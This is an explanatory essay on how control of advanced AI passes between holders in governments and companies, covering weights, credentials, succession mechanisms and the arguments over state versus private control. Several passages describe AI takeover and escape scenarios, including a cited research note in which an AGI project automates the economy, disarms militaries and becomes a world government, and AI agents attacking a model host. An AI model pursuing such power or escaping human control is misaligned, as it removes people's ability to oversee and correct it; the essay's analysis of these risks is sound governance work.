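# How Control of Advanced AI Passes to New Hands in States and Companies

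## What it means to hold an AGI and to pass it on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that some experts expect AGI this decade and that it could pose grave threats to national and global security. Much of the debate about AGI is over who should control it first, whether a government, a company or some mixture of the two. But whoever has it will one day lose office, die, sell, go bankrupt or lose it to a stronger rival. Choosing the first controller therefore also means choosing how control will pass to the next.

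The holder of an AGI is the person or body whose instructions the system and its operators actually follow. The holder may not be the legal owner. A succession mechanism is any process, planned or not, by which one holder replaces another, from an election to a bankruptcy sale.

### What a new holder has to receive

A new holder needs the model weights, the computers, the access credentials, the authority to instruct and retrain the model, and a staff that obeys. These do not necessarily pass to the new holder together.

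The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. RAND, a US research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. They are the product of the money, data and computing that went into training, so an attacker who obtains them can exploit what RAND calls the developer's "crown jewels". Unlike most valuable property, weights can be copied. The buyer of a steelworks can be sure that the seller no longer has it, but the new holder of an AGI must both get the file and make sure that the old holder kept no copy, which is hard to prove.

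A file does nothing without computers to run it, and an AGI in wide use would need whole data centres. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will probably spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in its first two years on the stock market. Control of the computers might even be enough to unseat a holder. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a US government could corner the necessary computing power using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. This would effectively ban training the most advanced models anywhere else without nationalising any company, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that people dispute whether it is feasible.

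Credentials are the passwords, cryptographic keys and administrator accounts that let an operator load the model onto the machines, change it or switch it off. They cost almost nothing, and people drafting a contract or a constitution can easily overlook them. Only a handful of engineers may have them.

The authority to instruct and retrain is less tangible. Developers shape a model's behaviour in training, and some write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic has a document it calls a constitution for its mainline, general-access Claude models, though it also builds some specialised models that do not fully fit it. Whoever has the authority to amend such a document and train the next model on it has a large say in whose orders that model accepts and which orders it refuses. Someone who inherits the weights without this authority, or without people who know how to use it, may have a system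 that still behaves as the previous holder intended.

A new holder of an AGI also depends on the people who work on it. Hastings-Woodhouse, drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, sketches an AGI project under direct US government control. The technical teams work directly with the models, so they are the first to learn of a dangerous new capability. They must report it upwards and can trigger an emergency pause themselves. A board of technical experts has binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model or widen a system's permissions. A newly elected president would take formal charge of such a project on inauguration day, but would rely on the engineers to find out what the models could do and would need the board's consent to train the next one. If AI took over the engineers' work, a new holder would need fewer people to cooperate,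 which would make both lawful and unlawful handovers easier.

### When title moves and control stays

Arm, a British chip designer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, spent almost two years trying to remove the head of its Chinese joint venture after the board voted him out. Arm owned 49 per cent of the venture, and investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu owned the rest, according to South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture*. In June 2020 Arm said that the board had agreed to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, and had appointed two vice-presidents as interim leaders. Wu publicly disputed the decision and stayed. According to TechNode (2022), an investigation had found undisclosed conflicts of interest, and Wu took control of the company seal, or chop. The seal, which authorises a Chinese company's official documents, effectively let him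 keep running the company.

The dispute ended in April 2022. Pan, in *SoftBank wins key corporate battle in China by ousting defiant CEO*, describes how the Shenzhen authorities changed Arm China's registry entry, issued a new licence and granted a new seal. The company also declared its Weibo account to be its "sole official channel", since Wu might still control the others. Arm (2022) credited a unanimous board vote, but the board had also voted in 2020, without effect. The difference in 2022 was that the local authorities recognised a new legal representative and replaced the instruments of control.

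An AGI could be harder to recover than Arm China was. A company seal has force because the authorities recognise it, so they can void it and issue another. They can't do that with a copied weights file or a password, so a state that wanted to remove a holder who refused to give up an AGI would have to reach the machines and the people who run them.

Control can also split by territory. Nexperia is a chipmaker headquartered in the Netherlands and owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported that a Dutch court had upheld the suspension of Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, but that the headquarters complained the Chinese unit had ignored its instructions. When the court imposed further provisional measures in November 2026, Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect within China, according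 to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Control of an AI developer with data centres in several countries could split in a similar way, with a different holder in each country.

### The person, the ruling group and the organisation

Control can last or end at three levels. The first is the person at the top. The second is the ruling group around that person, such as a party, a regime or a founding team. The third is the organisation itself, the state or company with its staff, property and routines. A change at one level may leave the others untouched.

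NVIDIA, which supplies much of the AI industry's chips, went through a change of person in November 2026. On the 12th it announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and director, effective immediately, after 33 years. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and the board appointed its first chair and began a search for a permanent successor. The board said it expected operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue "without interruption". A board would say this even if it privately feared otherwise, so the statement is weak evidence about the years ahead. Investors were less calm, and a week later The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) described the resignation as a heavy weight on the company's stock. Still, the resignation left the company, its chips and nearly all of its management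 unchanged.

The ruling group can leave while the organisation stays, as when a governing party loses an election and the civil servants keep their jobs. The organisation can also disappear while the person in charge remains. A founder who sells a laboratory may run it for years afterwards as a division of the buyer, with the same staff and a new superior.

Who controls an AGI after a leader leaves depends a good deal on whether its operators obey an office or an individual. Operators who obey an office will take orders from its next occupant, but those loyal to one individual have no obvious instructions to follow when that individual dies. Whether control is permanent also depends on whether we look at the leader or the party. A party that changes its leader every ten years and never loses power has solved the problem of the ageing dictator, but its opponents would see no transfer of power.

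### How control changes hands

States and companies have similar succession mechanisms. The table pairs each mechanism with its nearest counterpart and gives a rough warning time for the usual case.

| In a state | Who triggers it, and how much warning | In a company | Who triggers it, and how much warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election defeat | Voters; the date is usually known months or years ahead, the result is not | Shareholders vote out the directors | Shareholders; weeks to months |
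| Term limit | The constitution; years | Planned retirement | The chief executive and the board; months to years |
| Removal by legislature or party | Legislators or party colleagues; days to months | Dismissal by the board | Directors; often none outside the boardroom |
| Resignation | The leader, often under pressure; hours to weeks | Resignation | The chief executive, often under pressure; hours to months |
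| Death or incapacity | Illness, accident or an assassin; from none to years | Death or incapacity | The same causes; from none to years |
| Coup | Soldiers or insiders; none if the plot stays secret | No lawful counterpart; an executive who defies dismissal comes closest | The executive; little or none |
| Conquest | A foreign state; days to months | Hostile bid, an offer to buy control against the board's wishes | An outside buyer; weeks to months |
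| Voluntary union with another state (rare) | Both governments; years | Agreed acquisition | Owners, board and buyer; none for outsiders until the announcement, then often months until completion |
| Collapse of the state | Loss of revenue, army or territory; long decay, often a sudden end | Bankruptcy | Creditors or the company itself; weeks to months |
| No counterpart within the state's own law | – | Forced sale or seizure | The government; days to months |

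States have more scheduled ways to transfer control than companies do. An outgoing president knows when the term ends and can prepare the files, the keys and the successor's briefing. Companies mostly lack such dates, and their handovers tend to start with a private decision by a few people. The staff who would operate an AGI might learn of a new owner at the same time as the press. However, a government can overrule a company's owners, while only a stronger state can overrule a state that holds an AGI.

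### Entrenchment and capricious control

Control of an AGI can go wrong in two opposite ways, through entrenchment or capricious control. Entrenchment means that those a holder should answer to can no longer remove it, or can no longer remove the heirs it chooses. It becomes lock-in when it lasts for generations because no ordinary event can undo it. Control is capricious when it changes hands or direction abruptly, for reasons unrelated to how well or safely the holder runs the AI.

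Measures against one danger tend to worsen the other because both dangers depend on the power to remove leaders. If a company's founders fear that investors will sack them over one bad quarter, they can issue themselves shares with extra votes, but then investors can't sack them for good reasons either. If a country fears a president for life and makes impeachment easier, legislators can use it as easily to pursue a vendetta as to respond to a safety failure.

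Huang's departure from NVIDIA shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of reason lies behind a leader's exit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, traces it to a two-week scandal over reported affairs and an alleged spy. The scandal seems unrelated to how well he ran the company, and two weeks is abrupt after 33 years. But a director could argue that even an unproven espionage allegation bears on security at a company so central to AI. If people can disagree about a case this recent and public, a rule that permits removal only "for good reasons" will not settle much by itself, because someone has to judge the reasons, and whoever does so holds part of the power.

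The trade-off is not strict, for two reasons. First, entrenchment protects against sudden changes in who holds power, but not against sudden changes in policy. A ruler whom nobody can remove can reverse every policy overnight, so a regime can be both entrenched and prone to sudden changes in policy. Second, some arrangements limit when or on what grounds a ruler can be removed while keeping removal possible. A fixed election date, for example, lets voters dismiss a government for any reason, but only after they have had time to think.

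### Who holds the leading systems in December 2026

Private US companies still have the weights, credentials and staff behind advanced AI. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse described AI development as mainly private, with minimal oversight, but the government has since become more involved. In September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

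The government has set up two new bodies since then. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to protect US AI technology from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) adds that the new Democratic majorities elected in November are likely to investigate the companies' recent conduct.

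CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the accord gained on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. These commitments add people to watch the models' holders but don't change who the holders are. None of them gives the government weights, credentials or the right to retrain a model.

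Ownership has moved more than control has. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a value of about $2 trillion, ahead of OpenAI, but The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's seven founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes and that a trust can elect or remove most of the board. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun, through equity stakes, government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes. That goes too far under the definition of a holder used here, at least for now, because a veto or a small stake gives a government influence over the holder, but the operators still take their daily instructions from the company.

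## The case for state control: elections and term limits

Some people want the US government itself to control AGI. They argue that if anyone has to control it, it should be someone the public can vote out. A president's term ends on a date known years ahead, voters choose the successor, and the courts and the legislature continue whoever wins. The public has no such vote on who runs OpenAI or Anthropic.

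### Who wants the state to hold AGI, and why

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the US government "will be at the helm" one way or another, that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power. He thinks a start-up can't defend itself against all-out foreign espionage, and that only government can provide "even a semblance of a sane chain of command", because the alternative is "random CEOs". Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as a "big believer in the American private sector" who nonetheless trusts the state with AGI because "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years".

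The espionage argument would support control by any state with a good enough security service, including one that never holds elections. Only the argument from checks and balances favors an elected government, so the case depends on whether those checks would still constrain a president who had an AGI.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Futurism reports that he added "I obviously don't know" and thought it unlikely on the current trajectory. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he also called for a close partnership between governments and AI companies. This is a weak endorsement of state control. Altman was speaking against his own interest, which normally makes a statement more credible, but he spoke soon after the Defense Department had threatened Anthropic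 with the Defense Production Act, and the journalist Casey Newton thought that he didn't want nationalisation, at least not yet.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues from the left for nationalisation, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. He objects to a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because the threshold only sets when regulators can block a release. But his underlying complaint, that a company is lobbying over the terms on which the state may overrule it, still stands. When he reprinted the essay in November as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*,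 he called nationalisation "a sovereignty question" and said the owners should get nothing for their shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each big AI company. His New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, says the government would get voting shares and "equal representation on each company's board", which it would use to block decisions that hurt citizens. The bill he introduced on 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, which companies would pay in stock to a sovereign wealth fund. Quartz (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million of AI revenue a year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, says that a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list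 supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. At current valuations, a 5 per cent dividend from the fund would pay everyone in the country a little over $1,000.

With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need some private shareholders to pass one. It might not get half the votes in a company such as Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority. That would depend largely on which class of stock was collected as tax. Executives, not the government, would still give the daily instructions, but public appointees could stop them.

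Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, expect the companies to influence the government instead. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They argue that the fund's stake in Nvidia would double in value whenever the company did, so its managers would back chip sales as keenly as any private investor, and the government would have a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. They point to Norway, whose state fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this has slowed the government's action on the climate without making the companies greener.

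They would rather tax data centres' energy use and have governments build public models to compete with private ones. Switzerland has built one, Apertus, though they concede it doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their warning about dependence is sound, but it also applies to their own proposal, because a government that relies on data-centre taxes will want more data centres. A public model well behind the leading ones also doesn't settle who should control them.

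Libertarians also object that public ownership could make a company's dominance permanent. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* recalls proposals in the 2010s to regulate Facebook as a utility because its dominance looked unshakeable. The share of American teenagers using it then fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. Regulating Facebook as a utility might have preserved that dominance. A government that owned half of today's leading AI companies would likewise have a reason to protect them from competitors.

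The idea of public stakes has some support on the right. President Trump said in June that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Reuters. But his administration is divided. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied "I hope not" when asked in September about government stakes in AI companies, BOL News reported.

### Do leaders leave when their time is up?

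Historically, governments have seldom lost power through elections. The political scientist Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups worldwide between 1788 and 2008. Incumbents lost only about one national election in five. Many of these elections gave the opposition no real chance, so the figure does not show how often incumbents would have refused to leave after losing. In *Acquiring the Habit of Changing Governments Through Elections* (2015), Przeworski also argued that once a country has had one peaceful change of party, further ones become more likely. This is a reason to give AGI to a government with a long record of handovers, such as that of the United States, and a reason not to give it to one that has yet to lose an election.

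Term limits are a harder test because they require leaders to leave even when they might well win again. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traces how 234 incumbents in 106 countries responded to term limits since 2000. According to an article by the researchers, quoted in Democracy Digest, about one-third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two-thirds of those succeeded. This means a little over a fifth of all presidents who reached the end of their term stayed in office.

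Presidents who evade term limits do it by legal means. Mila Versteeg told the University of Virginia School of Law that the attempts "never involve ignoring the constitution outright". The usual method is to amend the constitution, as Paul Kagame did in Rwanda. Vladimir Putin instead put a successor he could control, Dmitry Medvedev, into the Russian presidency for four years and served as his prime minister. In Bolivia, Evo Morales lost a 2016 referendum on changing the limit, and a friendly constitutional court set the limit aside the next year. Other presidents have brought in a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, or have postponed the election.

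Versteeg and colleagues found that courts mostly validated presidents' attempts to stay past their term limits, and they suggest that broad resistance movements are a better way to enforce those limits. In Burkina Faso in 2014, for example, crowds set fire to the parliament building when legislators were about to vote on an amendment that would have let Blaise Compaoré run again, and he fled after 27 years in power. Colombia's Constitutional Court is the best-known exception. Álvaro Uribe had already won a second term after an amendment allowed it, but in 2010 the court blocked a referendum on a third, and he left office.

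The case for state control relies on courts, which outlast any leader, but a president who has years to choose the judges can get a favourable ruling from them. Popular resistance seems to work better, but an AGI might weaken it more than any other check, since crowds succeed partly because soldiers and officials hesitate to act against them.

The worldwide rate is probably too high for the United States today. Five presidents have reached the end of a second term since the country adopted its term limit in 1951 (Eisenhower, Reagan, Clinton, the younger Bush and Obama), and all five left on time. But five is a small sample, and none of them had an AGI to give up, so it is hard to say how much too high the rate would be for a president who did.

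In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) doubt that the American rule is the best model even for ordinary presidents. They argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that makes them sit out a term than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to come back. Their absence also gives rivals time to grow stronger. The drawback for an AGI is that a former president who expects to return has a reason to leave loyal people in charge of the system, though also a reason to leave it in working order.

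### What the Twenty-Second Amendment leaves open

The Twenty-Second Amendment to the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Someone who has served more than two years of another president's term may be elected only once, but a vice-president who takes over in the second half of a term could still win twice and serve almost ten years in all. The amendment restricts election and does not explicitly bar a two-term president from holding the office again.

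A former president who can't be elected again might still return to office by running for vice-president and taking over when the new president resigned. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible" to be president from the vice-presidency, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers someone who is barred only from being elected president. An article in The Bulwark argues that Trump can run for vice-president in 2028, and compares the arrangement to Putin's years under Medvedev. The UnPopulist's *Nice Try, President Trump, But There Is No Third-Term Presidential Loophole* argues instead that the best reading of the Constitution rules out a third term, and that the clever arguments for one exploit gaps in a document that was never meant to list every trick.

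The dispute predates Trump's presidency. A 1999 law review article raised it, and Peabody returned to it after the 2016 party conventions in *The Twice and Future President Revisited*. It has since taken on more practical importance. In *The Twice and Future President*, Mulholland (2025) notes that the Trump Organization has sold "Trump 2028" merchandise and that Trump has suggested he is open to a third term.

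A larger gap is in the amendment's scope, since it governs who may win an office but not whom an AGI's operators obey. A former president could keep control of the AGI without breaking any term limit if his appointees still had the credentials and still followed his instructions.

The Twentieth Amendment fixes the dates of the handovers. The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. Americans next elect a president on 7 November 2028. A new Congress follows on 3 January 2029, and the president's term ends at noon on 20 January 2029. According to Dubach, Aschenbrenner expects the state to absorb the leading labs by 2027 or 2028. If Aschenbrenner is right, the current president would receive the system and have to give it up within about two years at most.

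### When the winner takes the system along with the office

The winner of an election takes over the whole executive branch, which would include any AGI the state holds. The winner might then refuse to hand the AGI on to a successor. Przeworski's work suggests that losing parties accept defeat largely because they expect another chance in a few years, and that winners let them compete because they may need the same tolerance later. If both sides believe that the next president could use an AGI to win every later election, the loser has much less reason to concede and the winner has less reason to let rivals compete. The argument that AGI would end turnover no matter who holds it starts from this worry.

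Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe free societies as being in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong for its citizens to control and one that is too weak to govern. They fear that AGI could push a country out on either side. A government that uses it for surveillance and control may become what they call a "despotic Leviathan". If private actors have the capability instead, the state may lose its legitimacy and its ability to govern. Supporters of state control rightly stress the danger of a powerless state, but state control increases the danger of a despotic one unless something inside the state restrains the president.

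Supporters of state control reply that nobody need hand the whole system to one person. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that favours a national project, concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". It calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. But the American nuclear chain of command allows the president alone to order a launch. It is good at stopping anyone else from ordering one, but a similar mechanism for AI would not protect the country from a president who meant to stay in office beyond their term.

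Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a more detailed design for dividing authority over a government AGI project. An act of Congress would create the project's expert board, so a new president could not abolish it by order. The board would decide minor and reversible matters by simple majority, but would need a supermajority to deploy a newly trained model inside the project or to resume training after a pause. The president could order an immediate halt to training without anyone's consent, but could not restart it alone. This asymmetry makes sense if the main fear is that someone will develop AI too fast.

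Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. Unlike that board, which can only advise, hers would have the power to refuse. She also suggests a special inspector general to audit the project. The president and the Senate would also choose the members of Sanders's commission, from a list drawn up by Congress. Either appointment process would achieve little if the next president could dismiss members at will.

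A board set up by statute would also give some protection against the capricious control that elections are prone to produce. Voters choose a president because of prices, immigration or party loyalty, and the winner takes control of AI policy too. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to notify the government and disclose the results of certain safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month he took office. A state AGI project that ran on presidential orders could change course just as fast.

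The design is weaker against entrenchment. Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board to technical safety as far as possible, to limit its power, and leaves the strategic use of AI to the president and the wider policy establishment. She excludes the concentration of power from her scope. So the board could refuse to approve a model that might escape human control, but would have no clear say if a president used an approved, obedient model to spy on opponents or to stay in office past January 2029. Congress could widen the board's remit to cover such uses, but that would make an unelected board worth capturing.

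Some routes to state control would also damage the institutions meant to make it safe. In an earlier essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman notes that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952. He suggests that packing the court, or threatening to, might get around this precedent, and he wants socialists to turn "the sprawling growth of presidential authority" against the owners of AI. If the plan worked, the AGI would go to a president who had just subdued the court meant to restrain him. Packing the highest court is also one way presidents escape their term limits.

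Even a well-designed board depends on the engineers who run the system to obey its decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse would give board members the same access to data centres, information and staff as the project's on-site contractors have. Members could then see what was happening, but their vote against the president would have no effect if the engineers followed the president anyway. Congress could also give the board some of the cryptographic keys, so that nobody could load or retrain a model without the board's cooperation. The president would then need the board's consent in practice as well as in law, and so would the next president, even one elected on a promise to change how the system is run.

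## The case for private control: owners who can be replaced and overruled

Supporters of private control point out that every company is subject to a government, which can regulate a company that holds an AGI, fine it, break it up or, as a last resort, send in armed officers. Rivals can also take the company's customers, staff can leave, creditors can force it into bankruptcy, another company can buy it, and anyone it harms can sue. A president who holds an AGI also faces courts and voters, but commands the federal agents and soldiers who would have to enforce a ruling against the White House.

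AI companies now face strong commercial pressure. The best models are expensive to train, lose value within months as newer ones appear, and behave so similarly that prices stay low, according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. A company in this market can't neglect its customers for long, and it may well fail. But the pressure comes from close rivals, so it would ease if one company pulled far ahead, which is when the public would most need something to restrain that company.

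### Why a company is the least likely to end up ruling

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the first AGI project might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever builds the AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would also settle questions the AGI's written rules left open and approve any change to those rules. The board would then control the AGI and, by default, the later systems the project built.

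If AI then improved very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), the project would soon have systems far more capable than any human. Its lead might become so large that nobody could stop it. Forethought imagines such a project automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, raising its own army or disarming other military powers without bloodshed. The project might give power back, but only if it chose to. Forethought admits that this is speculative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outside help.

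It also depends on who runs the project. Forethought compares a private company, a single government and an international group of governments, and thinks the company is the least likely to get that far. The company's own government starts with far more force and can monitor the company. Once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful, the government can take it over or threaten to. A national project has no such overseer at home, but foreign countries might still restrain it by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until they got a copy of the model weights. An international project would be harder for them to restrain, because its members would have more combined force, might own the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

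Forethought nevertheless thinks this scenario favours a government-led project. If a company came to rule, its AGI might obey the chief executive, which would amount to a dictatorship. If the AGI obeyed the company's formal governance instead, the chief executive could still outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would in effect rule everyone else. Democratic governments at least have experience of handling political power.

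Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country, since the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. The members would have a temporary agreement and renegotiate it after some years. Larger countries would have more votes, but each country's share of the vote would be fixed, because a country with AGI might otherwise create enough digital citizens to outvote the rest.

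On this view, a company is the holder least likely to end up ruling the world, but its rule would be the worst. If a company were a tenth as likely as a national project to reach that position, private control would be safer unless rule by a company were more than ten times as bad as rule by one government. Forethought offers no such numbers, and stresses that it is weighing only this scenario, not the whole question. Someone could accept its entire analysis and still prefer private control if they thought a government was sufficiently more likely than a company to reach that position.

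### Would the government notice, and could it act?

Forethought assumes that officials can watch a company closely enough to see when it is becoming too powerful, and that the government will still be stronger than the company at that point. A fast intelligence explosion threatens both assumptions, because a company might go from being a leading supplier to being unstoppable before officials can agree on a response.

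The US government has shown that it can act quickly to restrict AI models without owning the companies that make them. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after the government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The German broadcaster DW reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

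The episode is weaker evidence that officials would notice a danger in time, because they acted on models that Anthropic was already offering to customers. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan says he expects companies to make their most important decisions about models they use internally, before any release. Rules that apply only on release wouldn't cover those decisions. The government's testing programme has the same gap, because it is voluntary and covers the 30 days before a release. A company that used its best model only to build the next one would never have to enter the programme.

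A government might also hesitate to move against a company that its army relied on if it had no replacement. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Claude was then one of the few leading models available for classified work. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, still ordered it to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on classified work the same day. Having a replacement available made it less risky for the government to act, and it might have been more cautious if Anthropic had been years ahead.

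### The case against merging state and company

In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against every form of nationalisation. Senator Sanders and President Trump were both discussing public stakes in AI companies at the time. Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft".

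One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate US airline routes and fares. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn argued that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to protect the companies it relies on. President Carter later brought Kahn in to help reform the board, but Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to do so. An AI regulator that relied on two or three companies might likewise come to shield them from new rivals, which are one of the main checks on a private holder.

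Thierer also points to US Steel, where the Trump administration used a "golden share" to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He fears that officials with a stake in an AI company would use it to influence what its models tell people. But he also describes how Brendan Carr, who chairs the federal communications regulator, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. This example weakens his argument, because the government could put pressure on those broadcasters without owning them. Private control of an AGI would therefore protect free speech only if the law also limited what regulators could demand.

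David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He thinks a "central government AI" could rewrite history, watch citizens and give benefits only to people who behaved as officials wished. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his opposition partly to libertarian leanings and partly to what the Democrats might do with government stakes in AI companies. The second motive is partisan, but Democrats have the same reason to worry about a Republican president, and if control of AGI passes with the presidency, it will sooner or later go to someone whom half the country fears.

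Ball makes the most considered version of the case. He has a stake in the question. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he was joining the company to work on its policy and internal governance. But Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* recounts that he had already attacked the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic while at a think tank, so he did not adopt the view to suit his employer. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a government monopoly on the most advanced AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever was president. He also thinks it would make decisions worse. By his account, about 20 people are improvising the administration's AI policy, and 15 of them know little about AI. If they work in secret, nobody outside can correct their mistakes.

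Ball (2026) gives a deeper reason in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, his first essay for OpenAI's new policy blog. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to run the bureaucracy and taxpayers to fund it all. If machines could enforce orders and run the bureaucracy, and data centres could supply the revenue, a government might no longer need most people's consent, even if it still held elections. Ball proposes setting powerful bodies against one another so that none can dominate. A separate company that the government needed would be one such body.

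The companies' usefulness also makes the problem worse. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that AI companies have leverage because the state needs what they make, and gave the example of Project Maven, a military AI programme that has cut missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20. The change makes the army more dependent on its suppliers, but it also leaves far fewer people who can refuse an order.

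Ball doesn't want the companies to rule either, and writes that no single company or small group of companies should control the economy. In an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin, he worried about the imbalance of power if AI companies reached values of $50 trillion, about 25 times what Anthropic was worth when it listed its shares. His argument therefore supports having several competing companies, but offers little reassurance if only one of them has an AGI.

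### Founders, secrecy and the power to overrule

Critics of private control reply that owners can't replace founders who hold most of the votes, as Anthropic's seven founders do between them. But shareholders are only one check on a company. The founders' votes did not keep Fable 5 on sale in June. Founders also need engineers, who could quit, and outside money for chips. This answer works well for the AI companies of 2026, but it would work poorly for a founder whose AGI did the engineers' work and earned enough to pay for its own computers. Only rivals and the state could then restrain the founder, and rivals might be too far behind.

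Relying on the state again raises the worry that a company might hide what its models can do until it is too late to intervene. The project itself would at least be hard to hide. A leading model needs enormous data centres, and Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have defence contracts and good reason to cooperate with the government. Many employees would also know about the work, and any of them could report it.

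But the size of a data centre does not show what a model can do, and the company may not know either. Ball notes that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, they built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not foreseen. The better answer is to put independent inspectors inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. Ball favours independent auditors, and says Illinois passed a bill this year to require audits of the leading AI companies. The objection still holds if inspectors see only what a company chooses to show them.

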